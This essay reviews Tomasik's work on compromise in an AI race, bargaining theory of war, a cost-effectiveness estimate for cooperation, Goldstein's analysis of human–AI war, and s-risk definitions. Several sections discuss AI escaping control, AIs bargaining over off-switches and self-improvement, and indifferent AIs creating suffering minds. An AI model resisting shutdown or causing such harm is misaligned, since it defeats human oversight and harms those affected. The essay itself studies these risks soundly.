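Tomasik considered agents who get increasing returns from resources. Suppose an agent thinks that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter within reach, half of it yields (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4. A coin flip for all of it yields *M*²/2 on average, which is twice as much, so the agent would rather gamble than split the matter. Tomasik thought such agents were rare.

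Sacred values can also make bargaining harder. If people hold something sacred, offering them money for it can make them less willing to compromise. Tomasik noted that this happens with modern issues such as Iran's nuclear programme as well as with holy places. Negotiation is still possible, because people are more willing to give up something sacred if the other side does the same.

He also asked whether factions could keep a bargain across space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is 110 million light-years wide. Delegates from its edge would need 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the decisions would take as long to travel back. A trillion years would still allow about 10,000 rounds of talks, if one ignores the expansion of space. Checking compliance is harder than talking, because a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors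 and others might be unable to prove it.

One of Tomasik's solutions was to give every galaxy the same mix of factions, so that they could watch each other locally. Another was to reach a settlement before the first probes left Earth, either by allotting regions or by agreeing on one package of goals to send everywhere. With a single package, no faction could cheat by colonising more than its share. But the AIs carrying it would have to keep their goals for billions of years, which he thought would be very hard.

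### Why rational states fight anyway

If deals are so attractive, fights should be rarer than they are. Tomasik pointed out that two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows instead of risking injury in a fight. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities for and against gun control cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause both support, but Tomasik had never heard of an organisation that did this. He suspected that overconfidence was one reason people fail to make such deals, and he referred readers to political science for the causes of wars.

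The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, had asked the same question about states. Suppose two states are dividing 100 dollars, and each can instead pay 20 dollars to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 30 dollars on average to each, so both prefer any split between 31–69 and 69–31. More generally, if state A wins with probability *p*, the states' costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, and neither state is risk-loving, both prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The view that war is a failure of bargaining is the modern paradigm, according to an essay for IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict.

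In Fearon's example, the gain from bargaining comes from avoiding the cost of war. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists destroy nothing by fighting, so their gain comes entirely from the shape of the curve. Bargaining in an AI race could offer both kinds of gain. In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, two hostile teams can run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If a disaster is worth 0 to both factions, that risk lowers the value of fighting from 50 to 25 for each, and many more deals are better than fighting. Tomasik's example understates the case for compromise because it leaves out such losses.

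Fearon's theory also explains how bargaining can fail. States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. If both states are sure they would win the 100 dollars, each expects to keep 80 after the cost of fighting, and no split can give both that much.

*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2009), a survey that Tomasik cited, shows why bluffing is hard to deal with. Country A may be strong, with a three-quarters chance of winning, or weak, with a one-quarter chance, and country B can't tell which. To be sure of peace, B would have to offer enough to satisfy a strong A, but then a weak A would pose as strong to get the same offer. If each side would use up less than an eighth of the resources in a war, B does better to fight. The problem goes away if a strong country can prove its strength peacefully, for example by testing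 a nuclear weapon in public. An AI developer may be less willing to do this, because a demonstration also shows rivals what is possible.

Fearon allowed that some stakes might be impossible to divide, but he doubted that this explained many wars. States can add money or other issues to a deal, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families did over construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the real obstacle in these cases is that states might break their promises. Jackson and Morelli explain that two states could always hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and none of the damage, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. For AI, indivisibility is a weak objection to bargaining, because even if only one system can rule, its makers could try to give it a mixture of goals.

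Jackson and Morelli add two causes of war to Fearon's list. Leaders may gain from a war whose harms fall on other people. Bargains among three or more parties can also be unstable, even with full information and enforceable agreements. If three countries are equally strong and any two can easily defeat the third, at least one country must hold a third or more of the resources under any agreement, and the other two can gain by attacking it. Tomasik mentioned in an appendix that subgroups might break away from a general compromise, but his main example has only two sides. A race among several companies and states is more like the three-country case.

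### Could the winner of an AI race keep a promise?

Jackson and Morelli call commitment problems "probably the single most pervasive reason for bargaining failure". Both sides may prefer a deal to a war and still fail to reach it, because one of them will later have a reason to break it.

An example shows why this matters so much for AI. Suppose two powers share something worth 100 this year and 1,000 afterwards. If they fight now, each loses 20 and has an even chance of winning everything for good, so each can expect 530. An even split would give each 550. But by next year one power will be so much stronger that its rival would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 80 to the rival, so the stronger power would have no reason to give it more. Even if the stronger power handed over the whole 100 this year, the rival could expect only 180 from peace. The rival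 therefore does better to fight now, although both powers would have preferred the even split.

If the later prize were worth 100 instead of 1,000, the rival could expect 80 from fighting now and get 100 from peace, which leaves room for a deal. A shift in power is therefore most dangerous when the future is worth much more than the present. The race Tomasik described is an extreme case, because what the factions hold today is tiny compared with what he thought the winner would control.

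Fearon likewise traced preventive war to the inability to make binding promises, not to the growth of a rival's power itself. An advantage for whoever strikes first makes things worse, since each side must then fear that the other is about to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to competition over advanced AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. But such conditions don't always lead to war. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union, and officials under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower debated a preventive war but never started one. Jackson and Morelli report the view that such an attack seemed inconsistent with democratic principles, and suggest that fear of future instability may not have been strong enough.

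Tomasik described a race for the first general AI as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He admitted that enforcement would be much harder in the "wild west" of AI development, especially once one faction has total control and no opposition. He called for urgent research on how to make compromise work there but offered no solution. This is a serious gap because the argument for dividing the future assumes that somebody will carry out the division.

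The difficulty is greatest if the deal is a promise by the winner to share afterwards. It is smaller if the factions build a system together and give it the agreed mixture of goals from the start. They would then have to check that nobody was secretly building another one, which they could keep doing while neither side had won. Tomasik also pointed out that an AI race has many intermediate steps at which the parties can cooperate or defect, and a party that cheats at any of these steps still has something to lose.

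Bargaining works only while the sides are fairly evenly matched. According to Jackson and Morelli, an agreement without an outside enforcer lasts if power and resources are balanced enough that nobody expects to gain from war. A country can sometimes put off war through a series of carefully timed transfers, so that its rival always prefers the next transfer to an attack. Neither arrangement would restrain a faction that could already take everything, so the factions would have to settle before any of them had a decisive lead.

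### Making deals easier to keep

Tomasik's companion piece, *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013, last edited February 2016), collected remedies. The most ambitious, as in the arms-race essay, was a world government, which could enforce bargains between states. But states would first have to agree to create it, and Jackson and Morelli note that an international enforcer works only if its own members have reasons to enforce the rules.

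Tomasik also hoped to change what people want. If ecologists and welfarists came to care equally about both causes, they would choose roughly the policies a bargain would have produced, and neither would be tempted to cheat. He compared this to love and anger, which commit people to a course of action without a contract. He thought religious tolerance in Europe might have grown partly out of destructive religious wars. This idea addresses the commitment problem more directly than anything in the main essay, since a winner who shares the loser's values needs no outside enforcer. But both sides would have to change, roughly in proportion to their power, before either built the AI. If only one side changed, the other would get much of what it wanted without giving anything up.

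Tomasik also made more conventional proposals. He wanted governments to be more open with each other, and quoted the physicist Leó Szilárd's idea of giving foreign spies immunity, since they might be the only people able to convince an enemy that no surprise attack was coming. He adopted the political scientist Robert Keohane's advice to set clear rules with monitoring and penalties, and to make sure that states expect to keep dealing with one another. He also cited a review of 515 studies that found a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between contact among groups and the absence of conflict. That correlation is modest, and findings about ordinary contact between groups are weak evidence that contact would lead the people who build AI to show restraint.

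Tomasik expected few easy opportunities to promote peace, because so many people already work on it. He wrote that even teaching game theory could backfire, because some people who would cooperate by instinct stop when they start to calculate. He still thought a better understanding of game theory would probably help, since rational agents would eventually learn it anyway.

### What is a year of cooperation work worth?

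The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* gives a numerical estimate of the benefit. The text dates from January 2014, when the group was still called FRI, and its author last edited it in June 2016. The estimate is based on a single chain of events in which nations compete to build AI and enough work on cooperation leads them to compromise. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

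| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI for a few centuries | 40% |
| Strong AI arrives in that time | 20% |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations compete to build it for their own ends | 10% |
| Enough work would turn the competition into compromise | 10% |
| One year of one person's work, as a share of "enough" | 1 in 10 billion |
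| Share of future suffering that the compromise prevents | 1 in 1,000 |
| The difference between the nations' values would have been permanent | 10% |
| Chance that the work helps, minus the chance that it harms | 0.3 |

The 10 billion comes from assuming that 1% of the world's 5 billion workers would have to work full-time on cooperation for 200 years. The 1 in 1,000 comes from imagining two superpowers with slightly different concern for suffering. One would produce *X* suffering and the other 1.02*X*, so the expected amount is 1.01*X* if each is equally likely to win. The author supposes that a compromise could reduce this to 1.009*X*. Multiplying the factors together gives 6 × 10⁻²¹, the fraction of all future suffering that one year of work prevents.

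The other half of the estimate is the amount of suffering at stake. Bostrom had calculated that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ human lives at a time for 10¹⁰ years, or 10⁴⁸ years of experience. The author assumes that 10⁻⁵ of this is suffering and gives such a future a probability of 10⁻⁸. The author also applies an anthropic discount of 10⁻¹⁰, because it seems unlikely that people alive today are among the few who can shape so vast a future. The result is 10²⁵ years of suffering. Multiplying that by 6 × 10⁻²¹ gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented per year of work, or about 150 days per dollar at a salary of $150,000.

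Small changes to the assumptions can change the answer completely. The author gives the first two results below, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Anthropic discount | Chance that the work helps | Years of suffering prevented per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 65% | 60,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 65% | 6 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 65% | 0.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 51% | 4,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% | 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 45% | −20,000 |
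| 10⁻⁵ | 45% | −2 billion |

The size of the effect depends on the discount, which nobody knows how to set to within many powers of ten, but whether the effect is good or bad depends on the chance of helping. At 65 per cent, the harmful cases cancel out a bit more than half of the helpful ones, and at 50 per cent they cancel out all of them, however large the future is. Raising the probability of strong AI from 20 per cent to certainty would only multiply the result by five.

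"Lower bound" is therefore a misleading name. Most of the individual guesses are meant to be low, but a true lower bound would have to allow for the work doing more harm than good. The estimate includes a 35 per cent chance that efforts to promote cooperation hinder it, for example by upsetting nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't allow for successful cooperation increasing suffering. Tomasik raised a version of this worry in his list of remedies. He noted that surveillance and stronger governments probably reduce catastrophic risks and so make space colonisation more likely, which people who prioritise reducing suffering may not welcome.

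The author asked readers not to compare the figure with ordinary estimates of what charities achieve per dollar, because the inputs were "so noisy and arbitrary". Most of the value of cooperation probably lies in futures that the chain leaves out. The same 10²⁵ would apply to any other project that affects the far future, so it can't show that cooperation is the best one. And if physics allowed infinite computation, every second of work would prevent infinite suffering, which the author took as a sign of how incomplete such calculations are. The author relied more on a general argument that cooperation would leave later generations better able to handle problems nobody can foresee today. That argument is vaguer, but it doesn't depend on a discount of 10⁻¹⁰.

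### When an AI is one of the parties

Tomasik wrote mainly about human factions that want to use AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between humans and AI systems with their own goals. He considers only systems roughly as powerful as humans, because a far stronger AI would not need to bargain with people.

Goldstein expects the usual causes of war to be unusually strong. Test scores are weak evidence of who would win a war, and there is no record of earlier wars to learn from. He concedes that uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal if both sides are equally uncertain. A deal is harder to reach when their estimates differ, which is likely if humans and AIs reason differently or if humans refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

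AI capabilities may also jump suddenly. In later work that Goldstein cites, Fearon argues that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps are especially dangerous. Some of the most obvious things to negotiate over would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker, while winning the right to improve itself would make it stronger, so even a partial concession changes what each side can demand next time.

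He adds a problem that Tomasik did not discuss. Human enemies often limit their wars by observing visible lines that mean something to both sides, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same, and without familiar lines it may lack that confidence.

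Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, property rights and a vote for AI systems, and perhaps a territory such as Antarctica. Limiting growth would address the commitment problem most directly, but the competing developers would have to agree to it first.

### Does wealth make compromise harder?

Goldstein doubts that the parties could trust each other. The research group Forethought is more hopeful about trust but less sure that bargaining will gain the parties much. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future in which people with ordinary values turn the Milky Way into their utopia and a utilitarian minority gets all the other galaxies within reach, a result each group might consider nearly perfect. Groups can also share resources, for example by creating beings that are both blissful and wise, which could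 satisfy people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom.

Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could write "iron-clad contracts" and find deals that people would miss. Such contracts would solve Tomasik's enforcement problem, but only for factions that still had bargaining power when the contracts became possible. Forethought lists the concentration of power as an obstacle to moral trade because fewer moral views would be represented in the bargaining.

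The essay also questions the assumption in Tomasik's example that factions care less about each extra unit of resources. Forethought expects that very rich people will satisfy such wants early and turn to goals, altruistic or selfish, for which twice the resources are always twice as good. Two factions with goals like that gain little from a deal unless the same resources serve both, much like Tomasik's paperclip and staple maximisers. Similar values don't guarantee a gain either. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to trade than a worshipper and an environmentalist.

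An early agreement is more attractive because many people bargaining now would settle for the things they want most and leave the rest to others. Once they had those things, they would drive a harder bargain over what remained. Trade also gives ruthless parties a chance to extort others, and Forethought warns that even a few carried-out threats could destroy most of the future's value on views that weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. Suffering-focused views weigh outcomes this way, so Tomasik and his colleagues had more to fear from a badly designed bargaining system than most of the people they hoped to bargain with.

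## What is an s-risk, and how strong is the case that one is likely?

In 2011 Tomasik began to describe the futures that worried the institute most, which did not yet have a short name. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, he concluded that spreading into space would probably increase suffering. In September 2016 Althaus and Gloor made the risk of such futures a category of its own, the s-risk, alongside existential risk. In a footnote, they credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term, while the Effective Altruism Foundation gives Gloor part of the credit.

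The idea reached a wider audience in 2017. In June, Daniel presented it at an effective altruism conference in Boston, in a talk titled *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*. Baumann followed with an introduction, which the EA Forum's *S-risk* page dates to 15 August, and answers to common questions. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Informatica*, is the fullest treatment. It is also the safest guide to what the institute's authors thought before 2019, because a journal article can't be edited without notice. Its pages on how AI might cause suffering reprint material Gloor published in 2016.

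### An absolute and a relative definition

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk in absolute terms, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering in astronomical amounts, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel used the same comparison with Earth's past in his talk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's current version of Althaus and Gloor's essay defines s-risks in relative terms, as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to the future suffering that we should expect and could do something about.

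That version dates from August 2019 or later. No copy of the essay from before 2019 has turned up, but two sources suggest that it once used the absolute definition. Baumann quoted it that way in 2017, and the summary in a bibliography entry for the Center on Long-Term Risk essay has "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the current text has "cosmically significant amounts". The change has since made the sources inconsistent. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, quotes the relative wording and dates it to 2016. The written version of Daniel's talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), opens with the relative definition and gives the absolute one further down.

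The absolute definition sets a low threshold for any civilisation that spreads into space. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in misery and the rest in bliss, there would still be 10¹⁶ miserable lives around that star, tens of thousands of times the number of humans who have ever lived. Counting animals raises the threshold, because they may account for most of the suffering on Earth so far, but a civilisation with many stars would still easily exceed it.

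Under the relative definition, whether an event counts as an s-risk depends on how much suffering we expect in the future. Suppose we expect 10³⁰ units of suffering that we could influence. An event that adds 10²⁰ units might far exceed all the suffering in Earth's past, but it doesn't count because it is only one ten-billionth of the expected total. If we expected humanity to stay on Earth, a far smaller event would count. An event could even stop being an s-risk because somebody discovered a worse danger. The definition is useful for deciding what to work on, but nobody can say how likely an s-risk is, in this sense, without first estimating how much suffering there will be.

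Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. They call it an s-risk but not an existential risk, because happy beings would outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one and humanity would have fulfilled nearly all of its potential. The example fits the absolute definition, but it fits the relative one only if we expected little suffering without the event. If we expected even a millionth of the 10³⁵ beings to suffer, or 10²⁹, the event would increase that number by only 0.01%. The example may be left over from an earlier version of the essay.

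The texts also disagree about whether every s-risk is an existential risk. Daniel told his audience that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks. A June 2019 update to the Center on Long-Term Risk's text of the talk allows for exceptions, such as a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, which some people might consider humanity's full potential. Baumann had already allowed for exceptions in 2017. He counted an empty universe as an existential risk only, an uncontrolled AI as both, and suffering subroutines (parts of a larger program that can themselves suffer) as an s-risk only. But he added that if humanity's "potential" means its potential for a future without severe suffering, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, is on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site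 for AI safety research. It keeps the absolute definition and treats s-risks as an example of existential risk. The dispute is about the word "potential" and does not affect how likely any of these futures are.

### Three kinds of bad future

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each person. A fatal car crash and extinction are both terminal, but extinction affects everyone rather than a few people. Sotala and Gloor point out that his later chart had room for a "hellish" level beyond "terminal" but left it empty. They put in it a world where everyone lives in hellish conditions.

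To show that some lives are worse than death, Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients. Most considered it worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. Those patients were mostly imagining such conditions, and people often cope better than they expect to, so Sotala and Gloor also mention people who chose euthanasia after living with a severe illness. This is decent evidence about individuals, and extending the claim to civilisations requires only that many people could be in such a state at once.

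The worst case isn't the only one that concerns them. They distinguish three kinds of outcome, which can overlap.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example | Classical utilitarian view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers more than all beings in Earth's history | 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones | Bad, but perhaps an acceptable price for more happiness |
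| Net suffering | At some time, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones | 60 trillion unhappy and 40 trillion happy people, followed by better ages | Bad, but perhaps an acceptable price for more happiness |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all people who will ever live | The same 60 to 40 balance in every age | Never acceptable |

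The two net categories depend only on how many people are suffering or happy, not on how intensely. If 49 per cent of people were being tortured and 51 per cent were mildly content, Sotala and Gloor would not call it a net suffering outcome, though most people would think it much worse than an empty world. The table still helps to sort the arguments about likelihood, because a future with astronomical suffering is far easier to reach than one in which suffering predominates for ever.

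### Tomasik's 70 per cent

Tomasik gave a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevented. No copy from before 2019 has turned up to show when he arrived at this estimate. It covers only suffering, so someone who also values happiness could accept it and still welcome colonisation, as he acknowledges in a footnote.

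Tomasik weighed how space colonists might reduce suffering against how they might add to it. They could send what the philosopher David Pearce called "cosmic rescue missions" to help wild animals on other planets. But nobody has found any, alien life may be mostly bacteria and plants, and environmentalists would want to leave it alone. Colonists might add to suffering by spreading Earth's animals, which we know can suffer, or by simulating nature for science or for its beauty. Tomasik suspected that simulation would matter more than making other planets habitable, because that would take thousands of years and he expected digital minds as intelligent as humans within a few hundred.

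His best argument is about energy. Life on a planet uses only a tiny part of its star's light, and Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's. A civilisation that collected most of that light could run far more minds than any biosphere. Even if it rescued every wild animal within reach, it would add to total suffering unless its own minds suffered extremely little per unit of energy. Total suffering would therefore rise if those minds were conscious and nobody took great care over how they felt. Neither condition is certain, so the 70 per cent estimate is a considered guess that nobody can check.

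Aliens complicate the estimate, because they might colonise the same region of space if humans don't. Tomasik supposed that colonisation by compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering as colonisation by aliens. If *P* is the chance that aliens would otherwise come, human colonisation causes less expected suffering when *P* is above one half. But humans may lose control to something as bad as the aliens, such as a rogue AI. If the chance of that is *Q*, and the harm from alien colonisation counts as 1, the expected harm from human colonisation is *Q* + 0.5(1 − *Q*). With *Q* at one half, *P* would have to be above three quarters. If a rogue AI did three times as much harm as the aliens, and aliens were as likely as humans to lose control to one, *P* would have to be above seven eighths. Tomasik found it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. Still, he called such calculations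 a main reason he doubted whether colonisation from Earth would be good or bad.

He also considered the argument that humanity should survive because later generations will know more and can still choose not to expand, but he didn't trust them to choose well. He thought that if people discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to create more minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

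### Suffering that nobody wants

An AI can cause suffering without wanting to. Althaus and Gloor describe a misaligned AI as a morally indifferent optimiser that would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly. They cite natural selection as a precedent, since it produced a great many animals in pain without aiming at anything.

Sotala and Gloor explain why suffering might be useful to such a system. Pain evolved to steer behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that needed worker programs might build them to feel pain for the same reason, and if it faced no rivals it would have no need for empathy. The workers might also feel little pleasure. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, fear and anger prompt specific reactions such as flight or attack, while joy leads people to play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI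 trying to stay in control would need the specific reactions but might have no use for workers with resources of their own.

But evolution had to work through small changes to nerve cells, while an engineer can start afresh. Someone in Boston asked Daniel why a superintelligent AI would make minds that suffer when it could make minds that feel nothing. He pointed to machine learning, in which programs improve by receiving signals about how well they have done. He said later programs with a similar design might suffer to a large extent, without claiming that those of 2017 did. The number that would suffer depends on what suffering requires. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI could accidentally create huge numbers of suffering programs. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, it would be rarer.

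The AI might also create minds to study them, a danger Bostrom called mind crime. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that simulates people in detail to learn psychology and then deletes them, or one that simulates the evolution of life to estimate how common aliens are.

Some of the s-risk scenarios in these writings involve an AI that does roughly what somebody asked. A utilitarian AI might calculate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, and so build robots that suffer if those were the quickest to design. The AI's makers might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy with no rules, and some of the owners would be cruel. An AI that learnt its values from history might pick up the wrong ones, such as those of the opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth in Victorian London, who worried more about "improper" dreams than about pain.

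Some scenarios don't require a powerful AI in charge. Bostrom had pointed out that in an economy of digital workers, the anxious or unhappy ones might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument requires economic pressure to favor well-being. Advanced technology could also give sadists victims who never die, or fill computer games with characters who can suffer.

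### How much less likely than extinction?

Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. He reasoned that anyone who takes that extinction risk seriously needs only a few more assumptions to take s-risks seriously too.

For an AI that has escaped human control to cause an s-risk, machines must be able to suffer, the AI must find suffering minds useful, and it must create them on a vast scale. If each condition has a 50% chance once the previous ones hold, one takeover in eight leads to an s-risk. If each has a 20% chance, one in 125 does. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, responding to the talk, guessed that s-risks were about a hundred times less likely than existential risks, and that the available work against them was perhaps ten times less effective. Daniel gave no number and argued mainly that the extra conditions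 are possible, but his claim holds only if each is quite likely. Routes to an s-risk that don't start with a runaway AI would narrow the gap in likelihood between s-risks and existential risks.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's text, Daniel also denies that concern about s-risks is Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is a reason to obey religious commands. Pascal's hell rests on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, while worries about s-risks draw on scientific theories and knowledge of how the world works. He is right that this is a better kind of evidence, but it doesn't follow that the probability is high. He also puts the burden of proof on people who fear extinction from AI but not s-risks. Yet someone who doubts that machines can suffer, or that an AI would need machines that suffer, has given a reason to treat the two risks differently.

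### Do many small chances add up?

Althaus and Gloor also answer the charge that these scenarios are too speculative by arguing that the prediction that powerful AI without compassion will cause vast suffering is disjunctive, meaning that it comes true if any one of many things happens. Each scenario may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be fairly high. They cite psychological research in which people underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen, and even rated it as less likely than one of those events alone.

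The arithmetic supports them if the scenarios are independent. With ten scenarios at 2 per cent each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. But Daniel said that the most plausible scenarios nearly all involve artificial minds that can suffer. If such minds are impossible, none of those scenarios can happen. The table shows what happens when ten scenarios depend on one shared condition and are otherwise independent. Each scenario has an overall chance of 2 per cent in every row.

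| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each scenario if it holds | Chance of at least one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 18% |
| 25% | 8% | 14% |
| 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 4% | 50% | 4% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% |

A long list of scenarios therefore matters most to people who are already fairly confident that machines can suffer. For someone who thinks this very unlikely, the tenth scenario adds almost nothing to the first. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration, and most of the published scenarios are given no probability.

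The argument also works for good outcomes. Ten independent ways to fill space with happy minds, at 2 per cent each, would give the same 18 per cent chance of at least one, and a single future could contain both kinds of mind. Althaus and Gloor admit that an indifferent process might produce happy subroutines as well as suffering ones. They reply that people who give suffering at least somewhat more weight than happiness will still tend to find the risks larger than the benefits. They also argue that far fewer arrangements of matter would count as highly valuable than as strongly bad. Their example is a brain that forms by chance in empty space and lasts a few seconds. Few people would care much if it were happy, because its happiness would not be part of a real life, but many would care if it were in agony. The first reply is openly ethical, and so is much of the second, since the example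 shows what people value rather than which brains are likelier to form.

Sotala and Gloor offer evidence for a factual asymmetry between good and bad outcomes. In many fields, from taming animals to keeping gut bacteria stable, several things must all go right, and one failure is enough to spoil the result. Psychologists have also found that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, and that on average people never fully recover from disability or divorce, while the pleasure of a wedding or a new job fades. Sotala and Gloor also cite evidence on the other side, that people in the slums of Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders would expect, although life satisfaction is not the same as freedom from painful feelings. These psychological findings are about people, whose minds evolution shaped, and may not apply to designed minds.

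### What a little doubt does to optimism

Some prominent effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor called this overconfident, because nobody can rule out errors in the forecast or unforeseen developments. They also suspected wishful thinking, since people dislike dwelling on horrors and find it more pleasant to work towards a utopia.

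Even a small chance of being mistaken greatly lowers the expected ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure of the million-to-one ratio and assign a 1 per cent probability to a future of the same size that is half happiness and half suffering. Nearly all the expected suffering comes from that 1 per cent, and the overall ratio falls from a million to about 200. Extreme optimism therefore requires near-certainty about the distant future, which nobody has.

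But a ratio of 200 is still very good by most people's standards. Doubt makes an extreme forecast more moderate but gives no reason to expect more suffering than happiness, and Althaus and Gloor don't claim that it does. They thought the expected ratio of happiness to suffering was above one, and plausibly quite a bit higher, if one treats extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally important. They were less confident about the typical future, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios with enormous amounts of it.

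### Lazy, not evil

Sotala and Gloor report several objections from people who expect the future to go well. Ben West argued in 2017 that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and the farms would close if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have similarly reduced the demand for slaves. On this view, cruelty is a side effect of poor technology and should decline as technology improves.

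Sotala and Gloor use slavery and meat production to show that new technology can create suffering as well as remove it. Ships that could cross the Atlantic carried nearly 12 million Africans into slavery, and people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. West conceded that efficiency might still produce terrible outcomes, such as game worlds full of conscious characters. His argument depends on whether the cheapest way to do things involves suffering, as it did for meat in the twentieth century. Nobody knows whether it will for digital workers.

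Carl Shulman's 2012 objection considers futures in which someone deliberately produces pleasure or pain, using as little energy as possible per unit. Suppose a civilisation spends 1 per cent of its energy on the purest pleasure it can make and 0.1 per cent on the purest pain. If a unit of each takes the same energy, there is ten times as much pleasure as pain, and together they may far exceed whatever ordinary minds feel. Even a slight tendency towards kindness could then make the future good on balance. The argument depends on pleasure and pain taking about the same energy per unit. If pain took only a twentieth as much, there would be twice as much pain as pleasure.

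Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely, unless an uncaring singleton prevents anyone from making optimised pleasure. It does much less to reduce the likelihood of s-risks as they define them, because spending 0.1 per cent of a galaxy's energy on pure pain would cause astronomical suffering, however the rest is used. The possibility of optimised pain also makes the worst cases worse, especially if someone creates it as a threat.

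Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that reducing the risk of human extinction is good in expectation, partly because humanity's descendants might relieve suffering that would otherwise continue among wild animals and perhaps on other planets. DiGiovanni replied that scenarios in which those descendants relieve more suffering than they cause are not likely enough to support this conclusion for people who give suffering strong priority. He called the likelihood of such scenarios a crucial question that needs more research. He also opposed any attempt to make extinction more likely, partly because it would discredit efforts to reduce suffering. The two sides disagree over much the same question that Tomasik answered with his 70 per cent estimate. Tomasik's point about energy favours DiGiovanni, because humanity's descendants can relieve at most the suffering that already exists,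 while their expansion could create far more.

### Which parts depend on ethics?

Whether machines can suffer, whether suffering would make them more useful, and who will control the future are largely factual questions. A utilitarian and a Buddhist who agreed on the answers could agree on how likely each outcome is. Sotala and Gloor also argue that nearly every moral view gives some reason to prevent s-risks. Utilitarians count suffering as bad, and people who believe in rights can object to trapping a mind in agony. The argument is persuasive but modest, because having some reason to prevent something doesn't make it a priority.

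Daniel warned his audience against that slip. He rejected the tempting argument that we should prevent s-risks simply because they are the worst risks. He said this argument ignores how likely s-risks are, how much anyone can do about them and how many people are already working on them.

Priorities also depend on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a unit of suffering. A future with 200 times as much happiness as suffering is worth having for someone who requires 10 units of happiness per unit of suffering, but not for someone who requires 1,000. Both can want fewer s-risks, but only the first has a strong reason to spend money on preventing extinction as well. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, Knutsson (2025) considers extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because measures against one can make the other more likely.

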